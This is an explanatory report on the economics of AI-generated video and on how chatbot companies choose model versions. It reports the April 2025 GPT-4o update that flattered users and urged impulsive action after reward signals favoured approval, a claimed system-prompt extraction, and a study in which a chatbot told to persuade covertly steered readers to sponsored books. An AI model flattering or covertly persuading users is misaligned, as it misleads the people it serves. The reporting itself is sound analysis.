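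In a separate test, Kapwing opened a new YouTube account and scrolled through 500 Shorts. It classed 104 (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", its term for compulsive, nonsensical videos that often involve AI. Some coverage overstated these results. Ammon News described all 104 as slop, although an AI-generated video isn't necessarily careless, and The Daily Dot's *Make it stop* reported that 20% of YouTube videos were slop.

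One account can't show what new users typically see. If the 500 videos had been independent draws, the margin of error on the 21% would be about 3.6 points. But a feed adapts to its viewer, and a researcher who pauses on a suspicious clip to judge whether it is AI may get more like it. The mix changed during the session. The first 16 videos included no AI and no brainrot. If a third of the feed had been brainrot from the start, a run of 16 without any brainrot would happen about once in 600 attempts. YouTube may start new accounts with established hits, or it may have adjusted to how the researcher watched.

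Kapwing has a commercial interest in the findings because it sells software to creators and gains publicity from a striking number. Its report contrasts "principled and talented creators" with the "sloppers" it says crowd them out. Anyone can check the public view counts, but Kapwing set its own definition of slop and chose which income estimate to use, and both decisions affect the headline.

### Audits of a single topic

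Other investigators pick a subject and look for the AI channels that exploit it. The most substantial audit of this kind from 2026 is *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The lab traced a network of more than two dozen channels that imitated news reports, with synthetic hosts, automated narration and synchronised posting. The channels mixed real events with invented ones, including destruction that never happened. They had nearly two billion views and close to two million subscribers, or about 1,000 views per subscriber, compared with about 285 for Kapwing's 278 channels. The higher ratio suggests that recommendations or searches brought in many viewers, though a few devoted subscribers could produce the same ratio.

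Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, also examined videos about the trial of the musician Sean "Diddy" Combs. It identified 26 channels that combined AI with false claims and had drawn nearly 70 million views from about 900 videos in a year, an average of roughly 78,000 views per video. The thumbnail of one half-hour video showed a made-up quotation from Jay-Z.

The investigators went looking for AI content, so these audits can't show how common it is. They are better evidence of harm than Kapwing's survey because anyone can check whether a building was destroyed, while whether content is "careless" is a matter of taste. The audits don't show how many viewers believed what they saw.

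Likes have been a poor guide to enjoyment since at least 2024, when AI-generated pictures of Jesus merged with shrimp spread across Facebook. Weedon and colleagues recount that spam networks posted many of these images to build engagement and later sent users to scam sites or ad-filled pages. A like on such a picture might express devotion or amusement, or it might come from a bot. Li and Banks note concerns that coordinated bots inflate engagement.

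Similar businesses exist outside social media. In France, the technology news site Next has identified about 8,300 AI-generated news sites, many of which sought traffic from Google Discover, the feed of articles that Google shows on phones. The count shows how cheap such sites are to open, but it doesn't measure their readership, which only Google and the sites' owners are in a position to know.

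### What AI content does to other creators' audiences

A channel with a billion views may have taken them from other creators or added to the total. To tell which, researchers need a comparison with what would have happened without AI. On the art site Pixiv, they can compare illustrations with comics, where AI was used much less. In October 2022 NovelAI, a separate subscription service, launched an image generator that people used to make pictures for Pixiv. It could produce single pictures but couldn't keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one comic panel to the next. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics.

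In *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, Kim, Jin and Lee use this difference to compare illustrators with comic artists before and after the launch, assuming that anything else affecting the site would affect both groups alike. They focused on creators who were already on Pixiv, fewer than 0.5% of whom switched to AI. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. New bookmarks, which viewers use to save posts, fell by between 28.5% and 32.4% per illustration relative to comics.

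The effect on output varied widely. The most productive 1% of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15%, while the less productive half posted about 7% more. Kim, Jin and Lee speculate that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. Earlier studies of prominent or highly productive creators found that output fell by 21% to 38%, which may overstate the effect on other creators.

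Illustrators whose posts linked to paid subscriptions or shops may have suffered more than the rest, but the result depends on which comic artists they are compared with. Their uploads fell by 14.3% relative to those of comic artists with similar links, compared with a fall of 9.4% for other illustrators. But uploads by comic artists with such links grew by about 12% relative to those of other comic artists. The regression results imply that commercial illustrators' uploads fell by only about 4% relative to those of comic artists without such links.

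The evidence that AI illustrations drew bookmarks away is stronger. For each franchise, such as Pokémon, the researchers divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. A rise in this ratio from 0.1 to 0.3 is associated with a further fall of about 21% in bookmarks per illustration. A change in a franchise's popularity can't easily explain this, because the analysis compares illustrations with comics from the same franchise. The corresponding fall in uploads is only about 3% and isn't statistically significant at the 5% level.

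The estimated loss of bookmarks could be too high for two reasons. When a viewer saved a comic instead of an illustration, illustrations lost a bookmark and comics gained one, which widened the gap between them. Bookmarks for illustrations and comics had also begun to diverge in the two months before the launch, which Kim, Jin and Lee attribute to an unusually large comics fair in August 2022.

Illustrators who joined Pixiv after the launch produced about 90% of its AI content. The newcomers who relied on AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. The established illustrators most exposed to AI responded by using fewer of the tags common on AI posts and by drawing characters from more franchises.

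Among recent posts by established creators, AI illustrations averaged 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for other illustrations. Many viewers evidently liked the pictures that replaced human artists' work, so although the results show a loss to those artists, they don't establish that viewers lost out. The results cover only the first six months after the launch, on a site where most artists earn little or nothing.

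Carnegie Mellon University describes research on creators who adopt AI rather than those who compete with it. Low-ability creators adopted it most quickly but then used it less, while high-ability creators were reluctant at first and used it more over time. AI also affected how the adopters' other videos performed, which an audit counting only AI videos would miss.

### When the platform supplies the generator

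On most platforms, creators bear the cost of making content, and the platform pays them only if people watch. A platform with its own generator could keep the creator's share by generating clips itself or having unpaid users prompt them. But it would then have to pay for the computing whether or not anyone watched.

*Why Sora failed*, by the investment-research company Sacra, puts the cost of a ten-second Sora clip at about $1.30. In YouTube's hypothetical example, creators of Shorts would receive that much for about 3,200 views, so an AI clip that a million people watch would cost the platform far less than paying a creator for one. But advertising in the example brings in only a tenth of a cent per view, so a clip made for one person would cost about 1,300 times what it earned. At that price, a platform has good reason to replace the creators of popular clips with AI, but very little reason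 to generate a private feed for each user.

In an early call with investors, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised "a whole new category of content", as 404 Media's *Zuckerberg* reported. In October 2025 he told investors that social media had started with posts from friends, then added creators' content, and that AI would now add "yet another huge corpus", according to the transcript published by MarketBeat (2025). On the following call he went further and said that Meta's apps would "generate great personalized content" for each user, as TechYes (2026) reported. Meta would need creators less if this content proved popular, though these remarks aren't plans to cut payments to them.

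Meta opened an AI-only video feed called Vibes in September 2025. In *Introducing Vibes* (2025), Meta says the feed is meant to help people find creative inspiration and try the company's AI tools, and that it will "become more personalized over time". The announcement doesn't specify which signals the personalisation would use. Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app by February 2026, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026).

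OpenAI gave a fuller account of its own feed. It launched the Sora app in the same month as Vibes to compete for the attention, and potentially the advertising money, that short videos attract, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026). In *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026), OpenAI aims to favour "creativity and active participation, not passive scrolling", and lists low-quality engagement bait among the things it might remove. The ranking system could use signals including views, likes, comments, remixes (new versions of someone else's clip), requests to see less of something and a user's ChatGPT history. Remixes fit the stated aim best, but OpenAI didn't publish how it weighted these signals, so outsiders can't tell whether a remix counted for more than a view.

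OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said at the launch that Sora should be judged by whether most users, looking back over six months, felt their lives were better for using it, according to the launch post that Chris Messina quoted on Product Hunt. The published signals include no survey that would measure this. OpenAI announced the app's closure on March 24, 2026, when the earliest users had had it for barely six months.

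Some evidence suggests that the feed encouraged participation. Nearly all users made a video on their first day and 70% did so when they returned, according to *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, an interview with the developers by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. The 70% excludes users who didn't return. This participation was also expensive, since a user who makes a clip costs far more to serve than one who scrolls.

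### Why Sora closed

Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that Sora topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had. Downloads then fell by 32% in December, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), and by 45% in January, according to Axios. If both are falls from the month before, Sacra's estimate of 3.3 million downloads in November implies about 1.2 million in January, which fits its estimate of about 1 million for February.

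*OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that Sora's daily users peaked at around a million and soon fell to less than half that. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) gives 4.7 million monthly users for March 2026. If about 500,000 of them opened the app each day, the average user opened it on roughly three days that month.

Estimates of Sora's daily cost differ by a factor of 15. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, gives about $1 million, and Sacra gives $15 million. At $1.30 a clip, the higher estimate would require about 11.5 million clips a day, or 23 for each of 500,000 daily users, so it can't be right for the app's last months unless most clips came from elsewhere. The lower estimate is still $2 a day per user. At the advertising rate in YouTube's example, each user would have had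 to watch about 2,000 clips a day for ads to cover that.

This history may mean that people enjoy AI videos mixed in with other content but don't want a feed of only AI videos. Sacra argues that people mostly watched AI videos on Instagram and TikTok, where Sora's clips also went viral. Downloads had been falling for months before OpenAI announced the closure, so the announcement can't have caused the decline.

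A large audience for AI videos on Instagram could simply reflect Instagram's size. Instagram has about 3 billion monthly users, while Sora had about 5 million. If both groups watched equally often, AI clips would need to make up only one in 600 Instagram views to match all viewing on Sora. A fair comparison would require knowing how long people watched the same clip on each app.

The other explanation is that OpenAI closed Sora because of its cost, copyright disputes and reputation. A spokesperson cited focus and growing demand for computing, in a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator* reported Altman saying that OpenAI needed to concentrate its computing on "automated researchers and companies". According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, the company had reportedly moved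 Sora's processing capacity to a model for coding and business products before the announcement. The Decoder reported that staff also worried that low-quality videos made for engagement would damage OpenAI's brand. Disney had agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion, but the deal ended before either company paid anything.

These pressures explain the closure well. At a cost of $2 per user per day, Sora would have lost money even if its audience had stayed, because more users would have made more clips. The pressures explain the earlier loss of users less well, since users didn't see OpenAI's computing bill, but copyright may have contributed. MWM, an app data company, blames the decline on safeguards that OpenAI introduced after users made deepfakes and copied protected characters. If people came mainly to put famous characters into absurd scenes, they could have left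 when they lost those characters, whatever they thought of AI-only feeds. But MWM's only evidence is that the safeguards and the decline roughly coincided.

Demand for making AI videos doesn't appear to have been weak. Kling, a video generator owned by the Chinese company Kuaishou, had 7.8 million monthly users in March, well ahead of Sora. But people who use a generator to make clips for Instagram may not want to watch a feed of other people's AI videos. The evidence of weak demand therefore applies at most to the feed, and it comes from one app that also had legal trouble and lost its novelty. Usage figures for Vibes would provide a useful second case, because Meta could promote it through Instagram and fund it from a much larger advertising business.

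### What only the platforms can measure

Much of this uncertainty would disappear if researchers could see the platforms' own records.

| Question | What outsiders can see | What the platform holds |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The feed of a test account | Every item shown to every user |
| Viewing | Total view counts | Seconds watched, skips and replays |
| Liking | Public likes and bookmarks | Requests to see less, survey answers and signs that an account is a bot |
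| Benefit | Almost nothing | Long-term surveys and return visits, matched to what each person watched |
| Payment | Estimates from view counts | Actual payments to each channel |

Since March 2025, YouTube has counted a view each time a Short starts or replays, with no minimum watch time, so public view counts reflect exposure more than viewing. YouTube bases its payments on a narrower count, "engaged views."

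The platforms' records still wouldn't always show which items are AI-made, because creators may not disclose it and automated detection makes mistakes. Sora and Vibes don't have this problem, since everything in them is AI-generated.

Records alone also wouldn't establish whether AI content benefits people. A platform could reduce AI content for a random group of users over several months and ask them and a comparison group how they felt about their time on the app. This wouldn't measure the effect on human creators, because both groups would see work by the same creators. To measure that effect, the platform could limit AI content in randomly chosen subjects, such as cookery but not gardening, and compare how creators' audiences and output changed in the limited subjects and in the others.

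## Interviews with the people who make AI content for money

Researchers have to talk to producers to learn how payment influences the AI videos they make, because public view counts show only which videos succeeded. Jiaru Tang of Queensland University of Technology and three colleagues did ethnographic research, which studies people in their own surroundings, among AI video producers in China between 2023 and 2025. Most producers of this kind hide their identities and working arrangements. According to *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a summary by the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, a typical producer could make more than 50 videos a week. Some reported earning A$2,700 to A$7,000 a month, or roughly US$1,700 to US$4,500. The summary doesn't give the number of participants or how many of them earned that much.

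At 50 videos a week, those earnings come to between A$12 and A$32 a video. Many producers fit the work around a job. Tang told the *Washington Post* that the average small creator she interviewed spent two to three hours a night on it (Harwell, 2025, *Making cash off 'AI slop'*). Someone who kept those hours every night and made 50 videos a week would have 17 to 25 minutes for each.

### From a viral clip to a template

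The producers in Tang's study treat each video as a disposable experiment. Their routine has roughly these steps:

1. Find a clip that has already drawn a large audience.
2. Work out which parts of it can be repeated, and turn them into a prompt or template.
3. Publish a few versions and check how many views they get.
4. Drop the format if the views are poor. If they are good, make many variations and post them from several accounts.
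5. Look for a new format when the views fall.

*‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) describes a TikTok search for "pet dance motorcycle" that brought up hundreds of videos of animals doing the same dance, all animated with one AI template. Some accounts posted dozens a day, and many of the videos had tens of millions of views.

Patrik Wikström, who supervised Tang's research, told Harwell that some trends last only three or four days. A producer who spends two days testing an original idea could miss half of a trend they might have copied. Copying is therefore often the better choice, even for producers who have their own ideas.

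Switching subjects can bring an account far more views, which gives its owner a reason to continue with the new subject regardless of personal interest. In January 2025, an Instagram account called FutureRiderUS was posting AI videos of a motorcycle in futuristic landscapes, which usually drew 20,000 to 30,000 views each. When wildfires broke out in Los Angeles, it posted an AI video of the Hollywood sign in flames and got a million views. Its next video, of firefighters rescuing baby animals, got 23 million, according to 404 Media's *Inside the Economy of AI Spammers Getting Rich by Exploiting Disasters*.

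Some producers leave even the choice of subject to the model. A 25-year-old in Phoenix who works as Infinite Unreality told Harwell that he asked an AI tool for something that would go viral. It suggested a kangaroo at an airport gate, and he made the video in 15 minutes. His request resembles the instruction in the tweet experiments, where researchers asked a model for more engaging text. The producer had put the market's goal into the prompt, so the model didn't need viewing figures.

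### Viewers' comments and the next episode

A producer can learn from a view count that a video worked, but not why. Comments can show why, much as the simulated users' written reactions did in El and Zou's training experiment. In *Audience in the Loop*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) studied how this works in Chinese micro-dramas, serials with episodes of one to three minutes. They interviewed 28 people, including scriptwriters, creators, editors at agencies that manage creators, and one actor.

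As they released episodes, the writers looked at reposts, popularity indices, viewers' tags, comments and the remarks that scroll across the picture. In response, they changed the pacing, the relationships between characters or the direction of the plot. Cao and colleagues conclude that reposts and tags reflect viewers' involvement more accurately than likes do.

Micro-dramas have to satisfy the platform's moderators before they reach viewers. Cao and colleagues call these moderators the "first audience", because their judgements encourage emotional hooks and trending topics and keep politically sensitive material out. The micro-dramas that the public sees therefore reflect the platform's preferences as well as the writers' guesses about viewers.

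AI-generated dramas were only one of the styles that Cao and colleagues identified, so their findings are mostly about how people respond to feedback, whatever tools they use. AI has since become the usual tool. Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, cites an industry association's figure that 95% of the roughly 128,000 short dramas released in China in the first quarter of 2026 were AI-generated. The AI-generated ones could account for a much smaller share of viewing.

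### Why the viewer's country matters

Weedon and colleagues cite rates of about $1 per thousand YouTube views in Pakistan and $5 to $7 in the United States, which give a Pakistani producer a strong reason to seek viewers abroad. Suppose someone in Lahore makes 50 videos a week and each gets 5,000 views, for a total of about 1.08 million views a month. Those views would earn about $1,080 from a Pakistani audience, or about $6,500 from an American one at $6 per thousand. Even if switching to English lost four-fifths of the audience, the American views would still earn about $1,300. Short clips may pay far less per view, but a similar gap between countries would create the same incentive.

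The money is also worth more in a country with low wages. PPC Land's *Platform payments fuel AI slop flood across social media* describes creators in India, Thailand, Vietnam, Indonesia and Pakistan who earn money from several platforms' payment programmes at once.

Chinese producers also go abroad because the domestic short-video market is close to saturation, one influencer told Tang and Wikström. They take a popular video from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, mute it, add AI narration in another language and post it on TikTok. Some run dozens of accounts aimed at different countries, a strategy they call an "account matrix". The languages include Swedish, which has only about ten million native speakers, mostly in a rich country, but also Indonesian, which has a huge audience with less money, so high advertising rates can't be the only attraction.

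A producer's country also matters, because platforms don't pay creators everywhere. 404 Media's *Inside the World of TikTok Spammers* describes a market for services that create TikTok accounts and cash out earnings, and for templates, stock clips and cheap video editors.

### Twelve million views and seven euros

The Burkinabè teenager who made the fake report of a coup in France ran into this barrier and received €7 for his 12 million views. At the rate in YouTube's hypothetical Shorts example, they would have earned him nearly $5,000. AFP's *The Burkinabe high school student who angered Macron with his AI video* suggests he received so little because his Facebook page wasn't yet earning advertising money and TikTok's payment programme normally excludes Africa. He said he had found a way around TikTok's rule, which brought in a little money.

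He had learned to make AI videos from training on YouTube, after seeing pages with millions of views and hearing that TikTok paid. By the time he made the coup video, he was selling training himself, and he used the video mainly to showcase it. If the five people who enquired had each bought one hour, he would have made about seven times what the video earned.

Facebook told President Macron that a teenager's video of a supposed coup in France didn't break its rules. The teenager deleted it himself after French journalists began to contact him, according to Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (2025).

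Money was his main aim, but he also told AFP that he wanted to scare people and to answer what he considers French falsehoods about the Sahel. Weedon and colleagues describe a classification that separates economic from political motives for making slop, and he had both. The hope of platform payouts had drawn him in, but a viral video would have advertised his lessons even if TikTok had paid him nothing.

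Mark Lawrence Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines, earned much more from the platform itself. He told NPR, in an interview that appears in MPR News' *‘AI slop’ videos may be annoying, but they’re racking up views*, that he made $9,000 from YouTube in May 2025, his best month. That is more than a year's pay in the entry-level job he expects to get after graduating.

Garilao makes one or two clips a day about a kitten and its exasperated father, and each takes one or two hours. At that rate, the month's work took 31 to 124 hours, so he earned about $70 to $290 an hour. He credits part of the result to adding "Italian brainrot" characters, popular AI-made figures such as a shark in trainers. Like the teenager, he found a subject that was already drawing attention.

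At the rate in the Shorts example, earning $9,000 would take about 22 million views, less than twice as many as the coup video got. Garilao was paid roughly a thousand times as much as the coup video earned. Access to a payment programme explains far more of that difference than popularity does.

### Sponsors, buyers and students

Producers have several other sources of income, and each rewards something slightly different.

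| Source | Who pays | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| Platform payouts | TikTok, YouTube or Instagram | About $5,000 a month from TikTok, for a loan officer in Idaho |
| Sponsorship and commissions | Advertisers and other clients | $200 to $300 for a five-second clip |
| Account sales | Someone who wants a ready-made following | Suspected, with no known price |
| Courses and prompts | People who hope to become producers | $29 a month from each of about 70 subscribers |

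The figures come from Harwell's interviews. The suspicion about account sales comes from *Shrimp, slop, spam*, in which DiResta studied Facebook pages that posted dozens of AI images a day, of cabins, carved watermelons and impossible sweaters. She and her colleagues speculated that the owners were building followings so they could sell the pages.

Sponsorship is harder to get without a recognisable person on screen. Creator Handbook's *Making AI video content for YouTube* says that AI video creators generally depend on YouTube's advertising payments because their channels can't act as influencers. This may make them less careful, because a producer with a dozen anonymous accounts can abandon one after posting a misleading video, whereas an influencer could lose sponsors who are paying for a good reputation. For commissioned clips, by contrast, the client pays whether or not the clip goes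 viral.

People who sell courses on making AI content earn money whether or not their students do. Adele, a 20-year-old in Florida, showed Harwell a screenshot of one TikTok video's earnings, $886 in four days. Her "AI Viral Club" brings in about $2,000 a month at full price. A man Tang and Wikström call Xiaonan started making AI videos after an internet company laid him off. He ran six TikTok accounts, each with more than 100,000 followers, and said they earned him over $5,500 in July 2024. He also charges for access to a chat group where he shares prompts, headlines and hashtags for each platform, and ways to avoid the platforms' rules. Similar groups trade tips on Telegram, WhatsApp and Discord, the journalist Max Read said in Ammon News. One recent speciality was videos of pressure cookers exploding on the stove.

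Xiaonan says he earns from a "productivity gap", meaning that he makes far more content than people who don't use AI. Every student he teaches narrows that gap. A similar gap narrowed faster in autumn 2026, when producers began using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. *After One-Click Video* (2026), by a professional video team, reports that a five-minute science video used to take five days, and that the team can now make three to five in a day. But tutorials and ready-made instructions for "one-click video" soon appeared on every platform, so competitors could do the same.

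### What producers gain

Many of Xiaonan's students were housewives, unemployed people and college students. One creator, a stay-at-home mother, told Tang and Wikström that the work was more pleasant than driving passengers or delivering food. It was easy to learn, cost almost nothing and needed only a phone.

Costs vary widely, however. Infinite Unreality budgets about $100 a day for AI fees, and a ten-second clip costs him about $7.50 to render. Harwell also reports that the maker of the airport kangaroo earned $15,000 in commissions in three months. Spending the full $100 every day would have used about $9,000 of that.

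AI also lets people without training or equipment start making films. KrASIA's *Inspired by viral hits, aspiring filmmakers are using AI* describes Liu Ziyu, a vocational school graduate working in real estate in Yunnan. His short film *Zombie Scavenger* passed 100 million views and brought an offer from a Hollywood producer. Meng Ke, who has no formal film training, made a prize-winning short in an internet café. These films are very different from content produced at a rate of 50 videos a week, but they reached their audiences through the same kind of platform.

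Tang argues that creativity in mass production moves into testing and optimising rather than disappearing. Daryl Anselmo, a video game artist in Vancouver, generates ten versions of a scene and picks one. He told Harwell that he often has to resist giving people the creepiest and most over-the-top videos. Perhaps he can afford to resist because companies pay him for consulting. Li and Banks suggest that creators whose income depends on visibility may not be able to afford to refuse to make what the platform rewards.

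### The people who earned nothing

Nearly all these income figures are the producers' own claims. Some are from an exceptional month, and most leave out AI fees and unpaid hours. People who sell courses also have a reason to exaggerate. Xiaonan revealed his July earnings during a live-streamed tutorial with more than 1,000 viewers, some of them potential customers.

Journalists usually find producers because a video has gone viral, so they rarely interview those whose videos few people watched. Tang's fieldwork is less skewed towards successes, since she interviewed small creators with day jobs, only a few of whom made $2,000 to $3,000 a month. But any researcher would struggle to find someone who gave up after two weeks.

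Interviews that miss the people who earn little or nothing could greatly overstate typical earnings. Suppose 100 people each spend 60 hours a month making videos, and five earn $3,000 while the rest earn nothing. An interviewer who spoke only to those five would hear from people making a good living at $50 an hour. The average for the whole group is $150 a month, or $2.50 an hour, before subtracting any AI fees.

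No one has published such a count for video producers, but CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, provides some evidence of the failures. *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI-made items have flooded the site and almost nobody is buying them. Customers there have to pay for what they choose, so AI content may do better in a free video feed.

Newcomers see the same unrepresentative sample as journalists do. The Burkinabè teenager started because he had seen pages with millions of views, and he would not have come across the pages with none. Stories of people making $9,000 in a month can therefore keep attracting newcomers and helping to sell the courses, even if the average newcomer loses money.

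## Company reports on how chatbot versions are chosen

Chatbot companies can choose between versions of a model much as video producers choose between formats. They rarely explain how they choose, but OpenAI did in May 2025, after an update to ChatGPT went wrong.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

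Training was part of the cause. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

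OpenAI's checks then failed to stop the release. Tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and in an A/B test a small group of users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts who try each model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off. Because OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, it had to weigh these impressions against the favourable test results, and it gave more weight to the results.

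By Sunday the company had noticed a problem. It changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the old and new prompts. The old one told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid flattery. If the claim is right, the old instructions may also have contributed to the problem.

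OpenAI promised to let concerns about personality, deception and reliability block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try new versions early, and publish known limitations with each update. Outsiders can check only whether it gives volunteers early access and publishes the limitations.

### Separating training from choice

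OpenAI's flattering model was a product of training, but it reached users because the company chose to release that version. In principle, choosing between versions could make a chatbot more sycophantic even if training did not. Suppose five candidate versions differ in flattery by chance but are on average no more flattering than the current one, and flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with how often users return. Releasing the version with the highest return rate would raise expected flattery by about 0.6 standard deviations, by the same arithmetic as choosing the best of several drafts. If each winner became the starting point for five new candidates that varied just as much, five updates would raise expected flattery by nearly three standard deviations.

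To measure the effects of training and of choosing which candidate to release in a real case, researchers would need a flattery score for every candidate. The gap between the old version and the average candidate would show the effect of training, and the gap between the average candidate and the released version would show the effect of the choice. OpenAI's account doesn't include these scores.

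Some evidence suggests that the new thumbs signal wasn't the whole cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The thumbs signal arrived only in April, so something else must have made GG sycophantic, possibly an earlier choice between versions or another part of training.

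### Which measures decided the release

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many candidates for the April update and used intelligence and safety tests to narrow them to a handful. A version called HH stood out in the A/B test. The table compares this reporting with OpenAI's public statements.

| Point | Press reporting | OpenAI's own account |
|---|---|---|
| Users liked HH | They preferred its answers | Confirmed |
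| Users came back more | They were more likely to return daily, according to four employees | A/B tests include "usage patterns", but the account gives no results |
| Testers had doubts | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy, according to three employees | Some testers felt the model was off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing |
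| Return visits matter to the company | They had become an important measure by April 2025 | Confirmed: the company watches daily, weekly and monthly return |
| Growth target | An October 2025 memo aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year, according to employees | Not confirmed |

Four employees said that HH brought people back, which is fairly good evidence that it did, but the evidence that return visits decided the release is weaker. OpenAI attributes the decision to "positive signals" from users who tried the model, which could also mean thumbs-up ratings or side-by-side comparisons.

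The two accounts disagree about the testers. If a team was already discussing sycophancy by name, the company had a more specific warning than it has admitted. Willison (2025), in a post on *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers the decision to trust A/B test results over the testers the biggest mistake.

A company's own report is most believable where the company admits an error, as OpenAI did when it said it had overridden its testers. Such a report is less reliable about causes, because the company decides which results to publish and nobody else can repeat the test. It also can't show how often companies make such choices. OpenAI explained this release because users complained loudly, and they would not have complained about a version that changed their behaviour without their noticing.

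### Advertising in chatbots

Advertising makes a chatbot a two-sided platform. Free answers attract users, and advertisers pay to reach them. Unlike YouTube, the chatbot's owner has no creators to share ad revenue with, because its own model writes the content.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By October 21, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The advertisements appear below answers, and only adults on the free plan or Go, the cheapest paid plan, see them.

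ChatGPT's advertisements are chosen by auction. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, calls it a relevance-weighted second-price auction but doesn't give the formula. In a standard version, the system multiplies each bid by the ad's relevance to get a score. A $4 bid with a relevance of 0.5 scores 2, and a $3 bid with a relevance of 0.8 scores 2.4. The second advertiser wins and pays $2.50, the lowest bid that would have matched its rival's score.

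OpenAI's revenue from a conversation depends on how advertisers pay. OpenAI earns more from additional messages if they pay per view, and more from users who are about to buy something if they pay per click. Most campaigns now bid for clicks or outcomes such as purchases, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company also keeps ads away from conversations about mental health. A long emotional conversation may therefore earn less than a short one about running shoes, although it could still make the user more likely to come back.

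Other companies have taken different approaches to advertising. Google put ads into AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, on desktop in May 2025, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (Southern, 2026) reports that ads also appear in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026), a marketing guide, says that Microsoft sells ads in Copilot and that Perplexity has stopped running them. Anthropic says that its assistant, Claude, is ad-free.

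In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." OpenAI could keep this promise and still try to bring people back more often. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) describes return visits as a sign that the product is useful, and says that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that it worked. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are also better evidence of benefit than minutes spent. But someone whose chatbot praises every business idea may keep returning because they wrongly believe the advice is good.

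### Whether advertising has changed answers

No published evidence shows that OpenAI uses advertising revenue to choose between model versions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a separate system that selects advertisements, so that a failure there doesn't delay the reply. This separation can keep an advertiser's bid out of an answer, but it wouldn't prevent a company from choosing between model versions based on advertising revenue.

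The marketing agency Seer Interactive claims in *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads* that the brands ChatGPT mentions began to shift in December 2025. The timing is weak evidence that the shift was connected to ads, since OpenAI updates its models for many reasons.

Random variation makes a real effect hard to detect. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues collected 1,536 answers to shopping questions for *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026) and found that the recommended products often changed when they repeated a request. If a product normally appeared in 20% of answers, researchers would need about 1,100 answers from before advertising began and as many from after to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%. They would also need a comparison group, such as countries where the advertisements had not yet launched, to rule out an ordinary model update as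 the cause.

How companies choose chatbot versions could matter a lot, because ChatGPT often sounds like a friend giving advice. Statements of personal preference appeared in 79% of its answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini.

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports "no impact on consumer trust metrics", without naming the metrics. Trust is a poor test of whether answers have changed, because people may not notice the change. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers choose a book to keep. They randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so readers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The last column shows how accurately readers identified the promoted books. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero.

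| How readers shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
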